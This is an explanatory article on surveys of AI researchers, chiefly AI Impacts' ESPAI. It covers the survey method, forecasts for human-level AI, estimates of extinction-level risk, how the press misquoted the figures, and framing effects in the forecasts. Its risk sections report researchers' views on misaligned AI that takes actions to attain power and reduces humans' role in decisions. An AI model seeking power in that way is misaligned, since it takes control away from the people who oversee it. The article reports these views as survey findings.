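# The role of expert surveys of AI researchers in policy on advanced AI

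## What are the surveys of AI researchers, and how did they enter policy arguments?

In surveys of AI researchers, people who publish on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will match human work and how likely the technology is to turn out very well or very badly. The best known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists and policy analysts quote its numbers, often in arguments over whether governments should regulate AI or slow it down.

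Surveys are attractive in this field because individual experts disagree so widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. Anyone can therefore find an expert who supports their argument, whereas people running a survey at least choose in advance whom to ask.

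### How ESPAI works

For the 2023 round, the organizers selected everyone who had published in the previous year at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. (Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences.) They wrote to every author whose address they could find, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. They described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that they left out any mention of risk so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. They also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders.

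The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. On the welcome page of the 2022 version, available in full as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents are asked for their "current best guesses". They then read a definition of human-level AI and forecast its arrival in one of two randomly assigned formats. Some estimate the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it exists, while others estimate the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Later pages cover particular tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling a LEGO set, then the long-run effects of AI on humanity and the value of safety research.

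Each respondent sees only a random fraction of the questions, and most questions reach between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, for example, each person got four tasks out of 39, which left about 250 estimates per task. This design lets the organizers ask far more questions than one person could answer in 15 minutes. They can also put the same question in two wordings to two randomly chosen groups, so that a difference in the answers beyond ordinary noise must come from the wording. The drawback is that the number of people behind any one result can be much smaller than the number who took the survey.

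*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the three definitions that matter most, along with the results for 2022 and 2023.

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore tasks for which being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. They should also judge feasibility, not adoption, so a robot surgeon would count toward HLMI even if no hospital could legally use it.

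*Full automation of labor* (FAOL) applies the same idea to jobs. It is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it is defined by what is feasible. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two definitions sound almost the same.

*Extinction-level outcome* is short for the survey's "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that nobody knows how respondents split their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and that the share for literal extinction may be low. A separate question, given to all respondents, has them divide 100% among five long-run results of HLMI, from "extremely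 good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This last category is even less specific, since extinction is only an example of it.

### Means, medians and shares

Suppose five researchers give the probability of an extremely bad outcome as 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 53%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 14%. If the highest answer were 93% instead, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would stay at 5%. AI Impacts reported the same median of 5% and mean of 14% for the "extremely bad" outcome in 2022. A minority with high estimates raised the mean, and the quarter of respondents who answered 0% could not offset them because no answer can be below zero.

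Reports also use a third summary, the share of people at or above some threshold. In the invented example, two in five gave at least 10%. In 2022 the real share was 48%, which shows how easily a median can jump when people answer in round numbers. If about a dozen of the 559 people who filled in the five boxes had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled.

To get a date, the organizers fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%. The published year for HLMI is therefore neither the mean nor the median of the dates respondents gave.

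### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover", about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount that poll and report their own from 2012–13, which set the pattern for later surveys. They asked respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and asked them to divide probability among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

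Their definition of HLMI was less demanding than ESPAI's. It required a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their sample was also more unusual. Of 170 answers, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that the two authors had organized or hosted, and only 29 came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The mix of respondents affected the results, since attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

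ESPAI replaced groups of this kind with lists of published authors.

| Survey | Whom the organizers invited | Answers | Results public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Attendees of AI conferences, a Greek AI association, the 100 most-cited authors | 170 | 2014 |
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2017 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | August 2022 |
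| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | January 2024 |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | September 2026 |

The questions stayed nearly identical throughout the ESPAI rounds, which makes the series useful for tracking change. (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* bills the 2024 round as the largest survey of its time. The 2023 round was larger.)

### The 162 respondents

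In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions about extinction. One, put to a random group, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause an extinction-level outcome. The median of 149 answers was 5%. The other asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause such an outcome, and the median of 162 answers was 10%. At least half of those who answered the second question therefore gave a probability of 10% or more. This led to the headline-friendly claim that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

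The sentence spread in the first half of 2023. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those repeating it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim in its bluntest form, that half of AI researchers believe "there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all". By May of that year AI Impacts could list citations of the 2022 survey in *The Economist* and several *New York Times* pieces, one of them co-written by Harari. It could also list citations in articles on three rather different policies: a Bloomberg column on why regulating AI would be essential, a Vox article on the case for slowing AI down, and a Politico article calling for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

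The small sample is a less serious fault in the sentence than it looks. The 162 people who answered were chosen at random from those taking the survey, and a sample of that size estimates a share near one half to within about eight percentage points either way. The software never showed the question to most of the other 576 respondents, though some readers assumed they had seen it and skipped it. When AI Impacts put the same question to a new and larger group in 2023, 661 people answered, and 51% of them gave a figure of at least 10%.

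The wording was more misleading. "Kill us all" drops the disempowerment half of the question. The sentence also uses the higher of two medians, which came from the narrower question, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI in general. AI Impacts attributed this to noise between two random groups, or to a specific story making an outcome feel more probable. And "AI researchers" refers only to the 17% of invited authors who replied. A fair and still remarkable version would be that about half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

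News outlets made similar errors with later rounds. Gizmodo wrote of the 2023 results that leading AI scientists see "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but 5% was the median answer to the general question. The median for the loss-of-control question, which Gizmodo's wording matches, was 10%. IFLScience described the 5% median as a mean.

### Institutional reports and the warnings of 2026

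Survey figures also reach policymakers through institutional reports, which can make their meaning less clear too. In April 2023, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023) attributed that view to a third of researchers and credited a Stanford report. The share and the phrase match a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues summarize. In that survey, 36% of 327 respondents agreed it was *plausible* that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and the rest disagreed. Respondents could agree and still think such a catastrophe very unlikely.

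The research organization RAND was more careful in its 2026 review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 ESPAI as the most recent large expert survey and consider it alongside prediction markets and models based on computing power. They advise governments to treat all such forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". They want governments to plan for AI as a defense ministry plans for an invasion, without first settling its probability. However, they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the questionnaire tells respondents to disregard adoption. RAND discloses that language models did most of the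 drafting and that staff checked the facts and citations, but staff missed this error. The error matters because it makes the decades between HLMI and FAOL look like a forecast of slow adoption.

When AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, the public was paying more attention to warnings from individuals. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that such estimates were not new, since the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had already given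 10% to 20%. Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Some coverage presented surveys alongside personal warnings. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* followed Hinton's 10% estimate with another 10% estimate from more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The 10% figure recurs throughout the debate but means something different nearly every time. Hubinger's refers to everyone dying within a decade. The 2022 ESPAI figure covers extinction or permanent disempowerment, through loss of control, at any date. The MIT figure is for more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which one very destructive hurricane can cause, within five years if nobody adds further safeguards.

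Laboratory staff who come forward may know about systems that the public has not seen, but they chose to speak, and colleagues who disagree had less reason to. AI Impacts wrote to the 1,580 people who responded in 2024, so their answers are a better guide to opinion across the field. However, those answers were published about two years after they were given.

### Three uses of a survey

People who cite these surveys are doing one of three things, and the demands on the data are very different in each case.

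The least demanding use of the surveys is to show that some AI researchers are concerned. Grace defends the survey mainly on this ground, because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers show that this is false. Almost any reading of the data is enough to show it. In 2023, 38% of 2,704 respondents, more than a thousand published researchers, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is true whatever the people who didn't respond think. Van Erven, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objects that such vague scenarios serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. That may be a good reason to discuss those problems instead, but it doesn't change the finding that many researchers are concerned.

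Analysts can also use a survey's figures in a calculation, for example by multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the loss it would cause and comparing the result with the loss from delay. Using the 2022 mean instead of the median nearly triples the expected loss. An analyst who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because equal trust means averaging their probabilities, but a few careless answers of 90% can then raise the figure a lot. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the figures as rough estimates that need closer analysis, rather than acting on them directly.

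Finally, some people treat a survey as a vote on policy. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a policy preference, which can't be inferred from a risk estimate. In the 2023 ESPAI, around half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome, but when asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. Sarma and colleagues observe that two officials can accept the same forecast and still decide differently because they weigh the harms and benefits differently. Researchers' experience in training neural networks gives them no special authority to decide how those harms and benefits should be weighed.

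## What have AI researchers predicted about timing and extreme risk?

The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the 2024 survey describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible by 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, their estimates of the chance that future AI advances will cause an extinction-level outcome had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

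| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead | Median for an extinction-level outcome | Want more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 10% | 72% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% | 70% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 5% | 68% |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | not asked | 49% |

(The 2022 date is sometimes given as 2059, the figure that Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first published.)

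### The date for HLMI

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are due to time passing, since 2061 was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2024. The other 19 are a real revision of the predicted date, from 2061 to 2042. The date barely moved between 2016 and the summer of 2022, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year and by another five by the end of 2024.

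The obvious explanation for the big jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. Chance is a poor explanation, because Grace and colleagues got a p-value of 0.0001 when they tested the shift among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. Random variation between two samples would almost never produce a difference that large. The 2023 survey also covered four more publication venues, but respondents from the added venues answered much like the others.

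It is harder to say what the researchers had changed their minds about. Both rounds included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. Forecasts for these moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within a decade, which left less room for movement, but one year is still very little compared with the 13-year shift for HLMI. More oddly, 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier. If researchers based their HLMI forecasts on what they expected of particular tasks, the two should move together. A plausible guess is that ChatGPT changed their general impression of how fast the field was moving.

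The 50% date also gets more attention than it deserves. In 2023 the averaged forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and the 10% date matters more to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival. The 50% date of 2042 is not firm, since respondents who considered occupations instead of tasks in 2024 gave a 50% date of 2098.

Researchers mostly expect that the transition from HLMI to machines far beyond human ability would probably take years or decades, though the chance they give to a very fast transition is too large to ignore. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Respondents thought a dramatic acceleration of technology in general, for example by a factor of ten, was somewhat more likely, at 20% within two years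 and 80% within thirty. These answers have hardly changed since 2016.

AI Impacts collected the newest of these answers in December 2024, and forecasts in this field go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. While its members were still answering, METR, which runs the benchmark used to measure this, added a new Anthropic model to it. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll was small, and it defined artificial general intelligence as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of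 intellectual tasks, a standard much easier to meet than HLMI. Its results can't be added to the ESPAI series, but they make it likely that researchers would now name a date earlier than 2042.

### Did the estimated risk double?

The median probability researchers gave for an extinction-level outcome rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but their worry did not double. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question had already given at least 10%, so a small shift in answers was enough to move the median to the next round number.

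AI Impacts asked about extinction in three slightly different wordings, and combining the answers gives a steadier measure. The share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10% or above rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, and the mean estimate rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. With 1,489 answers in 2024, sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the rise. But only about 10% of the invited researchers replied that year, down from 15% in 2023, so a change in who answered could explain some of it.

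The question about the five long-run results of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) provides a longer series. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" result was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although a different team got 2% in 2019 when it surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. High estimates became rarer between 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers who expect the technology sooner therefore do not automatically think it more dangerous, so an argument that treats shorter timelines as evidence of greater risk needs further support.

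On this question, the median probability of an "extremely good" outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome changed less.

### How much do researchers agree?

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, points out how widely the 2024 answers varied. The median was 10%, but about a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, about a quarter answered 25% or more, and some answered 100%.

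The middle half of respondents alone differ by a factor of 25 around the 10% median, which suggests that they disagree about how AI will develop or what it could do. If nearly everyone had answered between 8% and 12%, the differences would look like small errors in estimating the same thing. The median only marks the point with half the answers on either side, and surveying more people would locate it more precisely without reducing the disagreement. Similarly, the narrower error band around the 2023 HLMI forecast came from the larger sample and not from any convergence of opinion.

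Roughly three quarters of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or more, and roughly three quarters put it below 25%. There is therefore broad agreement that the chance is worth worrying about and that catastrophe is much less likely than not. Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field "can't agree on anything" and that outsiders therefore have no consensus to trust. This agreement is enough for an official deciding whether the subject deserves attention at all. One of Hanania's readers argues similarly in the comments that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to try to make it far smaller. A cost-benefit calculation would need a narrower range, because its result could change completely between 1% and 25%.

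Another reader notes that forecasters who give low estimates of extreme risk may be assuming that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. AI Impacts does not tell respondents what to assume about regulation, so someone could answer 1% because they expect strict rules. It would be a mistake to cite that answer as an argument against those rules.

Some public warnings fall within this spread. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with current and former staff of the large AI laboratories. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about one half. Nanda's lower bound equals the ESPAI median, and Irving's estimate would fall in the top quarter of responses.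 Both estimates are for extinction alone, so they are more pessimistic than the same number given by a survey respondent for extinction or disempowerment.

### Optimists who see a risk of disaster

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly two thirds of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run effects of HLMI, so they don't divide neatly into a hopeful camp and a fearful one. Averaged across all respondents, the probabilities were 23% for an extremely good outcome, 29% for a good one, 21% for a neutral one, 18% for a bad one and 9% for an extremely bad one.

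Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Optimists who did so made up about a third of the whole sample. Since 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, more than half of them were optimists. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

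This is why two reports can draw opposite headlines from the same question. "Most AI researchers expect AI to be good for humanity" and "most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction" are both fair summaries. Polls that make people pick a single answer hide this overlap. Playtech reports that 49% of respondents in the Cybernews poll expected a good long-run effect and 29% a bad one, but we can't tell from this how many of the 49% also feared a catastrophe.

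### Which dangers worry researchers most

AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion was second at 77%. Three other scenarios each drew between 69% and 72%: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and worsening inequality.

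The two scenarios about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended, came well below these. The one in which a powerful system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe drew 46%, and the one in which such systems gain power and reduce the human role in decisions drew 43%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by how much extreme concern they attracted, and the catastrophe came seventh and the reduced human role tenth.

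The risk estimates are consistent with this ranking and with a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. People who think the extinction debate is a distraction can point to both results. But deepfakes already exist, so respondents can be nearly certain of the harm, while most think an extinction-level outcome is unlikely. They can reasonably be more concerned about deepfakes and still give extinction a 10% chance. The ranking also doesn't show which harm researchers think would be worse, since they may report "extreme concern" about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. Engineered viruses, near the top of the list, are themselves a possible route to a catastrophe.

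The top concerns barely changed between the last two survey rounds. Concern about false information had been 86% in 2023 and concern about manipulation 79%, so both fell slightly, while estimates of extinction-level risk rose slightly.

Other answers from 2023 help explain the middling position of misaligned AI. AI Impacts showed respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will pursue the goal it was given at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention. In response, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The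 median respondent gave only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. That trait is central to the usual argument for extinction through loss of control.

In 2023, 55% of researchers also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% the year before. They may have had particular fears in mind, such as robots turning evil, but it would still be wrong to quote their risk estimates as an endorsement of whatever warning is in the news.

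### Support for safety research

The clearest majority in the surveys favors giving AI safety research higher priority. The share of respondents who wanted this rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. In 2023, 34% wanted society to prioritize such research "much more", and only 8% wanted it to have less priority.

Respondents compare their answer with the priority safety research has at the time. If the field has grown since 2016, this makes the trend more impressive, because even constant support for more work would mean that respondents' idea of how much is enough had risen. But AI Impacts defines safety research broadly, as work mainly meant to reduce the risks of AI rather than to make it more capable. Long-term existential risk is only one of its examples, alongside making models easier to interpret and studying how the public can benefit from AI, so a researcher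 who gives extinction a probability of zero could easily support more safety research.

Supporting safety research does not imply wanting less AI. In 2024, 34% of respondents said that faster global AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said slower progress would.

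## How much do timing forecasts change with the wording of the question?

The forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends heavily on how AI Impacts worded the question. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked other randomly chosen respondents what looks like the same question in different words, and their answers imply a date more than half a century later. The forecast also depends on the format of the answers and how the analyst combines them.

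### Tasks and occupations

The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) refers to "every task", while the definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) refers to "any occupation". For both, respondents are supposed to judge when automation becomes feasible, not when it is adopted.

In all four survey rounds, respondents have put full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. If anything, it should come slightly earlier, since people do many tasks that belong to no occupation.

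| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has narrowed since 2022, but only because respondents now expect both sooner. In each of the last three rounds, they put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI.

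In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question. No one contradicted themselves, but the 69-year gap between the two random groups' forecasts is too large to be chance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, writes that the combined forecast, taken literally, would mean that machines do everything better than people, including AI research, and humanity would "effectively sit on that for several generations". He attributes the gap to respondents assuming that life will stay normal and not thinking the question through.

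Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and AI Impacts still had no explanation for it in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Some possible explanations are better than others, though.

Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could allow for a war or a collapse that stops research, but this could explain the gap only if they thought such a disaster very likely. In 2023 the averaged FAOL forecast reached 20% in about 2051, by which time the HLMI forecast had passed 50%. If disruption accounted for the whole gap, the FAOL group would need to see at least a 60% chance of science breaking down by mid-century, since 40% of 50% is 20%, and that is hard to believe of a group that mostly expects AI to turn out well.

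The order of the questions may better explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then did the same for an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just put that occupation eighty years away can hardly say that all occupations will be automatable in twenty. HLMI respondents weren't reminded of the hard cases in this way, so the FAOL answers could be the more considered ones. But the exercise also invites people to think of jobs such as priest or athlete, which are hard to automate largely because customers want a human, and the FAOL definition tells respondents to ignore that preference.

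Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently. "Automation of labor" sounds like an economic change, so people may picture workers actually losing their jobs despite the instruction about feasibility. Careful readers have made this mistake, including Sarma and colleagues in their RAND report and, apparently, a reader in a LessWrong discussion, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, who explained the gap by saying that feasibility comes first and adoption follows, though the reader thought costs and laws should delay full automation of labor only slightly. "Occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does, and many researchers expect robots to lag behind software.

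The remaining explanation is a pure framing effect, in which "task" makes respondents think of something small that a machine might soon do and "occupation" makes them think of a whole person. The question order, the adoption reading and this effect probably all contribute. AI Impacts could separate them by giving a random half of the FAOL group the question without the preceding occupations, or with the disruption clause added. Fewer respondents would then answer the original version, which AI Impacts has kept nearly unchanged so that it can compare survey rounds.

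There is one weak outside check. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, HLMI requires the slowest area to finish, not the median one, so the check does less for the earlier date than it seems to. (It also ignores acceleration, which would make it too pessimistic: 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 17% said it had been faster in the first.)

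Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), and six of those gave only the HLMI date, while one gave both. The sample is small, but an official who knows the survey only through citations has probably never seen the later date.

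### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. It gives half the respondents fixed probabilities and asks for years (the fixed-probabilities framing), and gives the other half fixed years and asks for probabilities (the fixed-years framing). Each respondent keeps the same format throughout the questionnaire.

Someone with a settled belief that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 50% likely within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until it is 50% likely, and "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the 50% date was 17 years away in the group given fixed probabilities and 34 years away in the group given fixed years. AI Impacts combined the two and reported 2047. It would have reported 2040 if it had used only the first format, or 2057 if it had used only the second.

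The difference appears in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. According to Adamczewski, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given chance of HLMI gave medians of 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave medians of 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

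In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents gave later forecasts when asked for the probability of a milestone by fixed years than when asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability. The same happens with narrower milestones. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. In the group asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

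The format gives some reasons to expect earlier forecasts when respondents are asked for a year than when they are asked for a probability. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely assumes that it will become 90% likely, so even a doubtful respondent has to give a number. People tend to choose numbers on a human scale, and the median answer was 50 years. When asked for the probability within ten years, a doubtful respondent can simply write 0%. People may also start from a small number in both cases and not move far enough from it, which would make their forecasts early when they estimate years and late when they estimate probabilities. These explanations are guesses about psychology, and the data establish only the direction of the difference.

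A larger sample does not remove this error, because independent mistakes would largely cancel out but these lean in a consistent direction. Ten times as many respondents would just make the 17-year and 34-year estimates more precise. Combining the two is a reasonable compromise when there is no way to tell which is closer to the truth, but the resulting 24 years partly reflects AI Impacts' decision to give half the sample each format.

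AI Impacts is open about all this. Grace's FAQ lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's limitations.

### From three answers to a curve

Fitting a curve to each person's three answers lets AI Impacts combine the two formats. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. One sets the shape and the other, the scale, stretches the curve along the time axis. Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers in the fixed-probabilities group. If F(t) is the height of the curve after t years, the software looks for the shape and scale that minimize

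(F(5) − 0.10)² + (F(20) − 0.50)² + (F(50) − 0.90)².

The best-fitting curve has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. It gives 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at the three points, so it represents this person's answers well.

A second respondent, from the fixed-years group, might give that group's median answers of 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The best-fitting gamma curve gives about 12%, 27% and 51%. It misses all three answers because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but usually not through three.

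AI Impacts then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. After 20 years, our two respondents' curves are at 50% and 27%, which average to just under 39%. After 27 years, they are at about 65% and 36%, and the average passes 50%. The group forecast is therefore 27 years, although the individual curves reach 50% at 20 and 39 years. AI Impacts does the same with all 1,714 respondents to get its published date.

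Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see which of these steps matter. The choice of the gamma curve matters little, since the combined forecast hardly moved when he switched to curves that pass through all three points. But the gamma curve misrepresents some people badly, and he found very poor fits for more than 15% of the responses. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The formula causes such misses because it treats an error of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same error near 50%.

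How the curves are averaged matters much more. Adamczewski took the median height of the curves at each year instead of the mean, and he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
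| Both pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated date for FAOL is 2110, while Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The mean FAOL curve reaches 80% in 2843, but that year shouldn't be taken seriously as a forecast. At the end of this century, respondents' fitted curves cluster near 0% and near 100%. The mean cannot reach 80% until many of the curves in the lower cluster rise, which may take centuries. The median doesn't depend on how far away the most skeptical respondents put the event. It starts lower than the mean and finishes higher, so it makes the group look more certain about the timing.

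In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, the fixed-years group gives probabilities of full automation of labor (FAOL) for 10, 20 and 50 years, but nothing later. In 2023 the median answer for 50 years was only 10%, so most of these respondents never indicated when FAOL becomes as likely as not. The date came from extrapolating a gamma curve from three low numbers, which is a good reason to read 2116 or 2098 as "very far off" and not as a specific year.

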